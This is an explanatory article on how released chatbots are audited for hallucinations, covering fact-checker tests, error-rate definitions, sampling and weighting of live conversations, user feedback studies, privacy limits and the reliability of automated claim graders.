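# Auditing released AI models for hallucinations and correcting what the audits find

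## What a hallucination audit of a released model is

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, sometimes present as fact a statement that is false or that the source they cite does not support. Researchers call such a statement a hallucination. A hallucination audit is an organised search for these statements in a model that the public already uses. Auditors put questions to the model, or gather answers it has already given, and check the claims against evidence. Developers audit their own products, and fact-checkers, journalists and academics also carry out audits. Some findings lead to changes in the product.

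In 2026 an AI-generated picture of a broken aircraft window spread online, supposedly from a Ryanair flight on which a passenger had nearly gone out of the window. Since February, reporters at Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, had been asking several chatbots about such claims just before publishing their fact checks, using a neutral question that a reader might ask. When they asked about this picture, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all said it was real. The reporters asked again after the fact check was published, and all three answered correctly.

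Full Fact reports that the chatbots that changed their answers often cited its articles. Most likely, they searched the web, found the fact check and based the new answer on it. If so, the companies may not have repaired anything. The second answers are also weak evidence of how the chatbots would handle a new fake picture, because Full Fact had already published the correct answers. Other errors persisted after the fact checks were published. Two Gemini models continued to describe an AI-generated image of Earth from the Artemis II mission as real. Grok stopped repeating a false quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but in the same answer denied that he was the mayor.

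### False about the world, or false to a source

The Ryanair answers were factually wrong, and an auditor can establish that only with evidence from outside the conversation. In a simpler example from *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

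A hallucination can also misreport a source that the user supplied or that the chatbot found for itself. To check for this, the auditor opens the source and looks for the claim. Clubic's *Hallucinations de l'IA*, an explainer from a French technology site, notes that even a true claim can be a hallucination, as when an answer credits a correct date to an article that never mentions it. Bonk (2026), in *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*, cites a study that found that Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, contain facts that their cited sources do not support.

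Conversely, a model can produce a falsehood by faithfully reporting a bad source. Full Fact received an answer from one Gemini model claiming that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs, and the links given as evidence led to fake news articles. Other cases are mixed. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on a later Full Fact test, describes a question about how many migrants reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026. On 4 August Gemini gave 12,210, subtracting July's 2,316 arrivals from the running total of 14,526. Both figures were genuine and the subtraction was right, but the total ran to 1 August, so the result wrongly included that day.

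Kalai and colleagues follow the research literature in calling a hallucination "intrinsic" if it contradicts the user's prompt and "extrinsic" if it contradicts the training data or external reality. This only loosely matches an auditor's distinction, since their example of an intrinsic error, a miscount of the letter D in "DEEPSEEK", involves no document. An auditor needs to decide beforehand whether a true claim with a bad citation counts as an error, because that decision changes the score.

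### The model and the product

Strictly speaking, a model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that are set during training and determine how it turns a prompt into text. Almost everyone uses a model as part of a larger product. The developer puts standing instructions, called the system prompt, before the user's words. Retrieval fetches documents from the web or a database for the model to use in its answer. Some products contain several models and route each question to one of them, and filters may block an answer before the user sees it. An audit of the product tests all these parts together, so a wrong answer alone does not show which part failed.

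Corrections can likewise happen anywhere in the product. In January 2026 the Guardian reported that AI Overviews answered a question about the normal range for liver blood tests with figures that did not account for a patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. The Independent's *Google removes multiple AI health summaries* reports that Google then stopped showing an overview for that question and a close variant, but that the query "lft reference range" still produced one. Some hours later that query no longer did, according to iAfrica's *Google Pulls Some AI Overviews After Report Flags Misleading Health Information*. Google could remove these summaries without changing the model's weights. It also disputed the fault, saying its clinicians had found the information in many instances "not inaccurate". If they were right, the problem was a missing caveat, which can mislead a patient even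 when every statement is true.

The companies' replies to Full Fact rest on the same distinction. The charity had used an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send prompts to a model. OpenAI objected that this was not the typical consumer ChatGPT experience, and that Full Fact had supplied links to social media posts instead of the images themselves. Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date, and said its own retest on the Gemini website had "consistently debunked" the claims. These are fair points about what Full Fact tested. But Google's retest is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Google ran it after Full Fact had contacted it about the results, and by then a search could find fact checks.

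It can also be hard to tell which version of a model was tested, because a company can replace the snapshot (one fixed version of a model) behind a product while keeping the product's name. Full Fact chose three named Gemini models but used whatever the API supplied as ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4. Developers' own records have the same problem. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), the safety document released with one ChatGPT model, warns that its scores for earlier models come from their latest versions and may differ slightly from the scores at launch.

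### Counting the errors

OpenAI reports two error rates in that document. The claim-level error rate is the share of individual factual claims, across all the answers checked, that are wrong. The response-level error rate is the share of answers that contain at least one wrong claim. The two rates can differ widely. If every claim has a 2 percent chance of being wrong, independently of the rest, an answer with 20 claims contains at least one error with probability 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 percent. For an answer with five claims, the probability is about 10 percent. Real errors tend to cluster, because one mistaken premise can make several claims wrong, and clustering lowers the response-level rate for a given claim-level rate. Even so, a developer can improve the response-level rate just by making answers shorter.

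Abstention, when the model says it does not know, also lowers both rates. It adds no wrong claim, but the user may miss an answer the model could have given correctly.

Neither rate means much unless the reader knows where the questions came from. OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 Instant with its predecessor on three sets of prompts: some typical of ChatGPT conversations heavy in factual claims, some from conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, and some difficult medical, legal and financial questions. The grader, a language model with web access, looked for errors in the answers. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 Instant made significantly fewer errors on all three sets, but warns that the figures do not show prevalence, which is how often errors occur in ordinary use. The prompts are a challenge set, a collection chosen because models are likely to fail on it.

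Hard questions are useful in an audit because ordinary ones may produce too few errors to distinguish a successful repair from luck. If one ordinary answer in a hundred contained an error, 500 ordinary questions would turn up only about five. But the failure rate on hard questions doesn't describe daily use. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), from a company that rates the reliability of news sites, gives a failure rate of more than 28 percent for 11 leading chatbots tested on ten false claims then spreading online. That figure applies to how chatbots handle known falsehoods in the news, not to their answers about recipes or homework.

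To estimate how common hallucinations are, an auditor needs a fair sample of real conversations, and normally only the company that runs the product has one. In the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI uses a set of prompts that resembles real user traffic to estimate how often the model produces disallowed content, rather than how often it hallucinates.

### Why testing before release is not enough

Developers test models before release and catch many problems, but they cannot catch everything. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) notes that these tests mostly take place in controlled settings, which cannot reproduce the variety of what people ask. The paper comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and draws on three workshops held in spring 2025 and a review of 87 papers.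 A model may also answer the same question differently each time, as Kalai's three birthdays show, so a correct answer in testing does not guarantee a correct one after release.

Facts also change after release, so an answer that passed a test in spring can be wrong by autumn even if nobody has altered the model. In Full Fact's later test, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as British prime minister on 15 September 2026, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Several chatbots gave the weekly allowance for asylum seekers as £8.86, which the government had replaced in June 2025. TechSpot's *BBC study finds AI chatbots still get news wrong* reports that Microsoft's Copilot gave the correct date of Pope Francis's death but still described him as the current pope.

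Released chatbots also change between audits. In August 2025, NewsGuard found that the chatbots it audited answered every prompt and were wrong 35 percent of the time. A year earlier, they had declined some of the questions. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* reports that NewsGuard editor McKenzie Sadeghi attributed the change to web search. Chatbots that had once refused to answer or cited the date their training data ended now searched the live web, including pages planted by propagandists. This explanation is plausible, but a count of wrong answers cannot separate the effect of web search from that of any other changes the developers made that year.

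Someone has to keep checking a model after its release, and Rao and colleagues mostly discuss why this is hard. The worst obstacle to checking for hallucinations is probably the lack of "ground truth", a trusted set of correct answers to check against. In live use, these answers often arrive late, cost a lot or don't exist. For example, there may be no reliable account of a fake picture to consult on the day it appears.

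Information is also scattered. A developer may not know how another company uses its model unless that company monitors the use and reports back, and privacy law or contracts may forbid that company to share its logs. Users could supply some of the missing information, but workshop participants expected them to ignore pop-up surveys or respond only when unhappy. Human reviewers cannot keep pace with a fast-growing product, qualified ones are hard to hire, and companies have little incentive to publish their failures. In *Position*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop call for governments to collect and connect data on how people use AI systems and what goes wrong.

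Rao and colleagues collected opinions and published arguments, so their paper does not measure how much damage each obstacle does. It also leaves open how monitoring differs from auditing, a question participants raised. In practice the two overlap. Monitoring usually means measurement that continues as long as the product runs. An audit is a check with a defined set of questions and a verdict, either published or internal, and the auditor may repeat the check.

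### The steps, and who can take them

Auditing and correction form a repeating cycle. Auditors collect cases from users' complaints, conversation logs or questions they write themselves, and check each answer against evidence. Engineers then diagnose the cause, which may be a gap in the training data, a bad search result, an instruction in the system prompt or the model's tendency to guess, which training rewards. They fix the suspected cause and test the fix on the failed questions, on reworded versions and on questions the model used to answer correctly. This step includes regression testing, which checks whether a change has broken something or brought back an old error. The company then releases the new version and auditing starts again, because the fix may not work in live use and the world will have changed.

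The developer's own staff carry out an inside audit, and they can in principle follow a case through all of these steps. An outside audit is done by people who do not work for the developer and usually see only what a user sees. It is attractive because it is independent. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the October 2026 report by the charity Full Fact on its later test, argues that AI companies should not be "marking their own homework".

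Outsiders can collect cases, judge them and audit again after a release. They can narrow down the cause of a hallucination by rewording the question or reading the pages that an answer cites, but they can seldom confirm it without logs or weights. They cannot repair the company's product, test the repair before the public sees it or release it. If the developer has published the weights, an outsider can download and alter a copy, but this doesn't change the company's own service. To help people who use that service, the outsider has to either publish a correction where the chatbot's web search may find it or persuade the developer to act.

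## Collecting cases from live use

A developer can check only a tiny fraction of the answers that a popular chatbot gives. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) cites an estimate that ChatGPT handled 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025. Which answers the developer should check depends on what it wants to know. A representative sample of ordinary use shows how common errors are, but errors worth repairing are easier to find in complaints, medical questions and chats in which the user argued with the model.

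### Random samples

In a simple random sample, every eligible conversation has the same chance of selection. The sample can reveal errors that users missed and engineers didn't expect, and its error rate is an estimate of the rate across all eligible conversations.

A random sample of answers from live use can easily miss rare errors. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing an error at least once, an auditor needs a sample of roughly three divided by the error's frequency. That means 300 answers for an error that occurs in one answer in a hundred, and about 100,000 for one that occurs in three answers in 100,000.

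The auditor also has to decide whether to sample messages or conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method OpenAI uses to forecast how a new model will behave. They drew user messages uniformly from ChatGPT traffic, kept each conversation up to the sampled message and had the new model write the next answer. Sampling messages gives more weight to long conversations, because each message is another chance for the conversation to be selected, while sampling conversations gives more weight to people who start many of them.

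One heavy user can badly distort a sample. For *A paradox of AI fluency*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) drew 1,000 English conversations a month from WildChat, a public collection of chats by people who received free access to ChatGPT in exchange for letting researchers publish them. More than a fifth of the sample came from two unusual sources: a prompt for the image generator Midjourney that had gone viral in 2023, and apparently an automated agent in a gaming group. Potts and Sudhof left both out of their main analysis, though they say a product developer would have found them of significant interest. Auditors should report whether they kept such conversations, because the choice changes the error rate.

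Williams and colleagues found that the frequency of a given misbehaviour often varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. Changes to the system prompt and other updates may explain part of this. A developer that samples a single week on either side of a release could therefore mistake ordinary variation for an effect of the new model.

### Stratified samples and weighting

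To draw a stratified sample, the auditor divides the traffic into groups, or strata, by subject or risk, then picks cases at random from each. This guarantees enough cases from a small but important group.

Suppose that 95 percent of a chatbot's answers are on everyday subjects, and 2 percent of these contain errors. The other 5 percent are on medicine and law, and 12 percent of these contain errors. The overall prevalence of errors is the average of the two rates, weighted by their shares of traffic: 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 12% = 2.5%.

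A random sample of 1,000 answers would include only about 50 on medicine and law, with about six errors among them. That is too few to study, so the auditor takes 500 answers on medicine and law and 500 on other topics. The sample now contains about 70 errors, and its raw error rate is 7 percent, nearly three times the true prevalence.

To correct this, the auditor weights the errors in each group by the group's share of traffic divided by its share of the sample.

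| Group | Share of traffic | Answers checked | Errors found | Weight | Weighted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday subjects | 95% | 500 | 10 | 0.95 ÷ 0.50 = 1.9 | 19 |
| Medicine and law | 5% | 500 | 60 | 0.05 ÷ 0.50 = 0.1 | 6 |
| Total | 100% | 1,000 | 70 (7%) | | 25 (2.5%) |

The even split makes the overall rate slightly less precise. Its standard error, which measures how far a sample's rate typically strays from the true one, rises from about 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points. For medicine and law, the standard error falls from about 4.6 points to 1.5. An auditor who cares about medical errors will usually accept a less precise overall rate in exchange.

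The correction works only if the auditor knows each group's current share of traffic and has sampled at random within each group. If medicine and law grew from 5 to 10 percent of traffic, for example, prevalence would rise from 2.5 to 3 percent without any change in the model.

xAI, the developer of Grok, has used a sample of this kind for hallucinations. According to xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025), the company measured the hallucination rate on a stratified sample of real information-seeking questions from its traffic. It took the percentage of wrong claims in each answer and averaged those percentages over the answers, so a short answer counted as much as a long one. xAI does not name the strata in the announcement or say whether it weighted them. Even with the right weights, the result would cover information-seeking questions only, and not requests to write a poem or fix a program.

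### OpenAI's three prompt sets

OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 Instant for hallucinations on three sets of prompts, each chosen for a different purpose. The primary set is factuality-heavy. The user-flagged set contains de-identified conversations that went wrong for users of earlier models. The high-stakes set covers medicine, law and finance, where users particularly need correct answers.

OpenAI's warning that the error rates do not show prevalence also applies to the factuality-heavy set, even though that set looks most like a slice of ordinary traffic. OpenAI wanted to measure progress from one model to the next, so it selected prompts on which the model was most likely to hallucinate. It also does not say what share of ChatGPT conversations are factuality-heavy, so readers cannot weight the set's error rate by its share of traffic.

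Weighting could not make the user-flagged set representative, because nobody knows how likely a user is to flag a given error. If users flag one in five errors in computer code but one in fifty in medical advice, the set will contain far too many coding errors. To correct for that, OpenAI would need to know how many errors users didn't flag, which it could learn only from a separate sample.

A test set built from past failures can also favour a new model over an old one. Suppose two models make equally many errors, but on different questions. Prompts that users flagged while using the old model are mostly questions that model tends to get wrong, so the old model will score worse on them even though the new model is no better overall.

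Williams and colleagues tested how well such sets predict live behaviour. They compared their random sample with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved, for disallowed content such as sexual material. When the frequency of a behaviour in live use changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the random sample gave the right direction of change in 92 percent of cases. The challenging prompts did so in 54 percent, slightly above the 50 percent expected from guessing.

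This evidence concerns disallowed content, and hallucinations may behave differently. For GPT-5.4, forecasts from the random sample were also no more accurate overall than assuming each misbehaviour would stay as common as it had been under the previous model. Still, the comparison is a good reason not to treat a better score on a challenge set as proof of fewer errors in daily use. For conversations about mental health, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 system card reported measurements from live traffic alongside results from test sets, which it described as closer to a "worst case".

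### Complaints and corrections

A thumbs-down button lets the developer collect cases with almost no effort, but a press alone doesn't show why the user was dissatisfied. The user may have found a false date, or may have disliked the tone, the length or a refusal to answer. Someone has to confirm that the complaint was about a fact before adding the conversation to a user-flagged set.

Users also react inside the conversation, by correcting the model or asking again. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, looked for such reactions in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million conversations with 25 models. They read 223 conversations with more than one exchange and found 101 instances of feedback, spread over 77 conversations. The user repeated or rephrased the request in 37 instances, asked for clarification in 24, and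 praised the answer in nine. The user told the model that it was wrong in only 31 instances, and these include misunderstood requests as well as factual errors.

Software can search for these reactions in far more conversations than people can read, but it makes many mistakes. In the same 2024 study, a language model marked 134 passages as feedback. Only 58 were correct, and it missed 43 of the 101 that the researchers had found by hand. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) introduced a better prompt, but when a model had to label every user message in a conversation, it still found only about 36 percent of the feedback. Such a search can supply cases for an audit, but the number of passages it marks isn't a count of complaints, let alone of errors.

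Liu and colleagues also labelled 109 conversations by hand and found feedback in more than half of the later user messages. They counted as feedback requests such as labelling an axis on a chart, which may imply only that the first answer was incomplete. An auditor looking for hallucinations would have to discard many of these requests.

Liu and colleagues checked whether users were complaining because the model had refused to help. Refusals made up less than 3 percent of responses and were about as common among responses that drew negative feedback as among responses picked at random, which suggests that they caused few of the complaints. The study covered written reactions in two public collections, and people who give feedback by pressing a button may behave differently. Praise doesn't prove that a response was accurate, since some users praised the model for complying with a harmful request.

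### What a correction adds

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that developers need users' corrections even if a strong model can look for errors by itself. They ran the same experiment on planted errors and on real complaints.

Gemini 3 Flash planted errors in answers that OpenAI's o3 model had given to 500 hard questions on subjects such as programming, mathematics and logic. It made four flawed versions of each answer by reversing cause and effect, leaving out a crucial detail, swapping one name or number for another, or reversing a logical condition. In one of the paper's examples, it removed the word "inactive" from a command to delete inactive accounts, so the command would have deleted every account. Gemini 3 Flash also wrote feedback, as if from a user, explaining how to fix each error.

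Two models then revised the 2,000 spoiled answers, once with the feedback and once without it, and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged whether the error was gone. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86.3 percent of the errors without feedback and 95.6 percent with it. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, fixed 42.7 percent without feedback and 77.9 percent with it, although a table in the paper lists these figures as 49.2 and 80.8 percent.

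Vaguer feedback helped less. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 92.8 percent when told what the problem was but not how to fix it, and 89.7 percent when told only that the answer was wrong. A thumbs-down resembles the latter, so a developer has good reason to ask users what was wrong.

The real complaints came from public conversations. Many were not useful for a general repair, such as when a user asked for a pasta recipe and later complained that it should have been vegan. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to select the complaints that would apply to anyone asking the same question, and it kept 47.9 percent. On 1,000 of these, feedback raised the share of resolved issues from 70 to 89 percent for Gemini 3 Flash and from 26 to 53 percent for Qwen3-8B.

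The claim that models "can not detect" the signal rests on a further test. The researchers took the cases where only the revision made with feedback had solved the problem. They showed Gemini 3.1 Pro both revisions without the feedback and asked which was better. For revisions by Gemini 3 Flash, it chose the corrected answer in 54.6 percent of cases with planted errors but only 34 percent of cases with real complaints. In the rest, it preferred the uncorrected answer or called a tie. If this holds more widely, users' corrections can lead auditors to errors that an automatic check would miss.

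It may also explain why Liu and colleagues had found feedback so noisy. They used a scoring model to compare rewrites based on users' feedback with fresh answers written without it. On the LMSYS conversations, the rewrites won 19 percent of the comparisons when the scoring model was not given the feedback and 48 percent when it was. So the model had scored the rewrites too low, as Don-Yehiya and colleagues suspected, but even with the feedback it did not score them above the fresh answers overall.

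The 2026 experiment is convincing on planted errors but much weaker on real ones. The feedback on planted errors was written to be right, whereas real users are sometimes mistaken. A revision of a real complaint counted as a success if it did what the user had asked, which favors a model that has been given the request. The judge also agreed with human annotators much less on real complaints, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 on planted errors (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The paper's title is also too strong, because Gemini 3 Flash repaired 86.3 percent of the planted errors with no help.

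### Errors that nobody reports

The experiment starts with a complaint that has already been made. In live use, someone first has to notice the error, and a person who asks about an unfamiliar subject often can't. Don-Yehiya and colleagues (2024) mention a sample of 100 chatbot conversations from 2019 that contained 48 errors marked by annotators but only 11 instances of feedback.

Potts and Sudhof studied this problem in 100,000 English conversations from WildChat. They had AI models label each conversation as a success or a failure and record whether the user showed any sign of trouble. The models labelled about 63 percent as failures. In 79 percent of these the user gave no sign of trouble, in 12 percent the failure was visible, and 9 percent were mixed. The failures include answers that missed the user's purpose as well as false statements. One common type, which they call "the confidence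 trap", is close to a hallucination. The model gives a wrong answer with complete confidence and the user accepts it.

About 63 percent of the conversations behind the 79 percent figure consisted of one question and one answer, so the user had no later message in which to object. Among longer conversations, the share of invisible failures fell to 50 percent, which means an audit based on complaints would still miss many errors.

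Potts and Sudhof also gave 2,000 of the single questions to newer models. Failure rates fell from 41.7 percent to under 10 percent, and most of the remaining failures were again invisible. Only the fall in the failure rate is informative, because no user replied to the new answers and invisibility can't be judged without a reply.

Some users notice many more failures than others. In *A paradox of AI fluency*, Potts and Sudhof had a model rate how skilfully each user handled the chatbot. Among the most skilled users, 59 percent of failures were visible, compared with 12 percent among the least skilled. This difference comes partly from the rating method, which counted questioning an answer as a sign of skill and accepting it passively as a sign of low skill. An audit based on complaints will still include too many cases from people who argue with chatbots and too few from people who trust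 them.

In the 100,000 conversations, visible failure was most strongly associated with software development, where users can often test an answer and many are experts. If users don't complain about answers in another subject, they may just be unable to spot the errors. Auditors can address this by also sampling conversations without complaints, especially in subjects where an error could do harm.

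Developers can also train software to pick out suspicious conversations. OpenAI describes LASER, a method that combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to find the conversations most worth evaluating for safety. A similar search for hallucinations would find more errors per conversation checked than a random sample. It would probably be best at finding errors that resemble known ones. Developers could not use its results to estimate how common hallucinations are unless they recorded each conversation's chance of selection.

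Incident reports come from people outside the conversation, such as journalists, doctors or business customers, who can spot errors that ordinary users would miss. Few people who read Google's summary on liver blood tests would have known that the normal range depends on age and sex, so user complaints would probably not have revealed the problem. But incident reports over-represent errors that are dramatic or easy to explain, and they often arrive after someone has relied on the answer. A single report also doesn't show how common an error is, so the developer has to search its logs for similar questions and check those answers too.

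### Conversations that auditors cannot use

The sampling methods above require permission to look at users' conversations, which the developer often doesn't have. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train its models on individual users' conversations unless they opt out. It does not train on Temporary Chats, a ChatGPT mode that keeps no history. It trains on data from business products, including the API, only if the customer opts in. OpenAI says that when customers opt in, it uses their data to measure the quality of its models as well as to train them.

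These rules about training can also limit audits. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who allowed their data to improve OpenAI's models. They also excluded Temporary Chats and traffic from ChatGPT Enterprise, the API, the programming tool Codex and OpenAI's own employees. For technical reasons, they dropped every conversation with an attached file. About 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 remained, and they acknowledge that their estimates best represent this filtered traffic.

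The missing files are a serious gap for measuring hallucinations. People attach contracts, reports and articles and ask for summaries, and a model can misreport any of them. A sample without attachments will miss most of these errors, however large it is. The missing business traffic also matters because a law firm or a hospital may ask harder questions than the average ChatGPT user. But many companies supply the model with their own documents, which might make its answers more accurate. Excluding business traffic could therefore make the measured error rate too high or too low.

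Weighting can correct for a group with too few conversations in the sample, but not for one with none. Suppose the developer is allowed to read 70 percent of all answers and finds errors in 2.5 percent of those. If the error rate in the other 30 percent is 1 percent, the overall rate is about 2 percent. If it is 10 percent, the overall rate is 4.75 percent. A larger sample of the readable answers would not narrow that range.

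Complaints follow different rules. If a user who has opted out of training rates an answer, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation. In *Is my data used for model training?*, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes a similar exception for its business products. It does not train on business customers' data by default, but when someone rates an answer, it stores the related conversation for up to five years and may train on it. Business account owners can switch the rating buttons off. A set of complaints may therefore include people whose other conversations never enter a random sample, and leave out whole organisations.

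Before using conversations, developers also remove information that could identify the user. OpenAI automatically removes account identifiers and identifying details, and Anthropic separates each rating from the user's identity. This protects users but can make a claim impossible to check. If the software deletes a person's name from a question about their birthday, an auditor can't tell whether the date in the answer was right. It is also hard to know whether ten complaints came from ten people or one when they are no longer linked to users.

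Anthropic's stored feedback leaves out the raw content of files that Claude fetched from a connected service such as Google Drive, unless someone copied it into the conversation. The auditor may then have the user's complaint and Claude's summary, but not the document needed to tell which was right.

Public collections avoid some of these limits because their users agreed to publication. OpenAI tested whether WildChat could substitute for its private traffic by having newer models answer a representative sample of the old prompts. Williams and colleagues report that the resulting forecasts were weaker than those from private conversations but still informative. But people who know that strangers will read their chats may not ask about their own illnesses or legal troubles, so a public collection probably underrepresents the questions where a false answer does the most harm.

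## Judging whether an answer is false

An answer several sentences long can mix true and false statements, so auditors usually split it into single factual claims and check each against evidence. In a large audit, an automated grader does most of the splitting and checking, and people review some of its verdicts.

### Checking one answer

Suppose a user asks who Marie Curie was and the chatbot replies:

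> Marie Curie, an inspiration to every scientist since, was born in Warsaw in 1867. She shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics with her husband, Pierre, and won the Chemistry prize in 1911. She is the only person to have won two Nobel Prizes. She died in 1934 of an illness caused by radium.

The grader first lists the claims in the answer. When OpenAI tested GPT-5 on public sets of questions, it had its o3 model do this, following instructions included in the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). o3 had to write each claim as a sentence that made sense alone, so "She died in 1934" would become "Marie Curie died in 1934". It also had to list repeated claims only once and leave out fiction and anything irrelevant to the question. In OpenAI's example, two sentences about Barack Obama yield six claims.

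The grader also removes anything that evidence can't confirm or refute. No search could show whether Curie inspired every later scientist, so the grader cuts that phrase, which leaves seven claims.

| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Curie was born in Warsaw | Biographies agree | True |
| Curie was born in 1867 | Biographies agree | True |
| Curie shared the 1903 Physics prize with Pierre | Nobel records list both, along with Henri Becquerel | True |
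| Curie won the 1911 Chemistry prize | Nobel records agree | True |
| Only Curie has won two Nobel Prizes | Linus Pauling won in 1954 and 1962 | False |
| Curie died in 1934 | Biographies agree | True |
| Radium caused the illness that killed Curie | Some accounts blame radium, others her wartime X-ray work | Unsure |

In OpenAI's test, o3 checked claims in batches of ten, ran up to three web searches per claim and marked each one true, false or unsure. It could also see the original question and answer. If o3 had copied a claim from the answer incorrectly, it was not supposed to count the mistake against the model being tested.

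A careless grader could easily accept the false claim in the table. Curie is the only person to have won Nobel Prizes in two different sciences, and a page that mentions this can look like support for the broader claim. Citations can mislead in a similar way, because a real source may not support the claim it is cited for. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes HalluHard, a test that checks separately whether a source exists and whether it supports the claim. On research questions, web search cut Claude Opus 4.5's rate of faulty references from 38.6 to 7 percent, but the rate of content that the source did not support fell only from 83.9 to 29.5 percent.

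A person reviews the radium claim and might decide that the chatbot should not have presented one disputed explanation as fact. In that case, the claim-level error rate for this answer is two in seven, or 29 percent. If the person lets the claim stand, the rate is one in seven, or 14 percent. It would be one in six, or 17 percent, if the grader also treated the place and year of birth as one claim. Auditors need to settle such rules before they compare two models. The response-level verdict is the same in every case, because the answer contains at least one wrong claim.

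### From FActScore to current practice

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) introduced this method in *FActScore*. They split biographies into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information, and checked them against a chosen source of knowledge. An answer's score is the share of its facts that the source supports. The model's score is the average over its answers, leaving out abstentions. Min and colleagues warned that a model could therefore score well by abstaining often or writing very little.

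*OpenFActScore* (2025), which describes an open-source version, lists three assumptions behind the score: nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, all facts matter equally, and the source does not contradict itself. The radium claim shows how easily the first assumption can fail. The second is a problem in medicine, where a wrong dose would count no more than a wrong publication date.

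In 2024, Wei and colleagues replaced the fixed source with Google searches in a system called SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator). This let the grader check answers on many subjects against current information, according to *HalluLens* (2025). SAFE also rewrote vague claims and discarded irrelevant ones. The developers of VeriScore, another 2024 system, say SAFE discarded many claims it could have checked. VeriScore extracts only checkable claims and uses the surrounding sentences to interpret each one.

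Current audits may combine ordinary software, a language model and people. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026), a study of chatbots that fail to use evidence they have found, is a careful example. Software first checks whatever needs no judgement, such as whether a quotation appears word for word on the archived page. A language model from a different family than the models under test then reads the remaining cases. It must support each finding with a quotation, which software checks. The model can pass a case on its own, but adverse findings and split verdicts go to a person.

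This arrangement helps prevent correct answers from being marked false, but the grader could still pass a wrong answer. The researchers therefore use the grader for a type of check only after it has agreed with people on at least 90 percent of cases. They also grade a fixed 5 percent of cases by hand. A person regrades a random tenth of the grader's passes without seeing its verdicts, until 300 have passed cleanly.

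### How often graders and people are wrong

Graders do best when they only have to compare a short answer with a known correct one. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026), two people labelled 400 short answers that Gemini 2.5 Flash had already graded. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.97 between Gemini and one person, 0.93 between Gemini and the other, and 0.95 between the two people.

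Longer answers are harder to grade because there is no reference answer, so the grader has to find its own evidence. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tested VeriScore on 300 claims written by versions of a small Llama model. Two of the researchers labelled the claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. VeriScore matched their consensus on 84 percent of claims, which looks good given that the two researchers agreed with each other on 78 percent.

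However, where both researchers agreed, VeriScore was right on 97 percent of the claims it accepted but only 65 percent of those it rejected, so about a third of the errors it reported were not errors in the researchers' view. One likely reason is that VeriScore gives the same label to false claims and to true claims for which it finds no support. An auditor who wants to call a claim false should distinguish between these two cases.

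When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, the share of supported claims fell by about 20 percentage points for models that wrote long answers, and the ranking of the models changed. Two runs on the same answers produced identical lists of claims less than half the time. A small difference between two models could therefore easily come from the grading, even if the auditor uses the same grader for both.

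Graders can be too strict or too lenient. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a grader compared GPT-4o's answers to legal questions with official answers. Of all the answers, it failed 10.8 percent that people considered correct and passed only 0.9 percent that people considered wrong. Some of the answers it failed were accurate but lacked detail. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), 15 experts checked 80 claims from AI-written research reports against the cited sources. In 85 percent of the cases where the grader and an expert disagreed, the grader rated the claim fully supported and the expert did not. An auditor therefore needs to test the grader on the kind of answer being audited.

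The auditor's choice of test claims also affects how reliably a test measures a grader's errors. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), the grader, Gemini 3 Flash, missed none of the 46 unsupported claims one annotator found. But the researchers had balanced the sample by Gemini's verdicts, so it contained only about 50 claims Gemini had accepted. Even with no mistakes in those 50, the true rate of mistakes among accepted claims could be as high as 6 percent. At that rate, if Gemini accepted 95 percent of claims in live use, it could miss more unsupported claims than it catches.

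These tests treat people's verdicts as correct, but those verdicts are sometimes wrong. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims from long AI-written research reports in their own fields. The researchers hid claims with known answers among them, and four in five of these hidden claims contained a planted error. Working alone, the specialists judged only 60.8 percent of the hidden claims correctly. Rejecting every one would have scored 80 percent, so the specialists must have accepted many of the planted errors.

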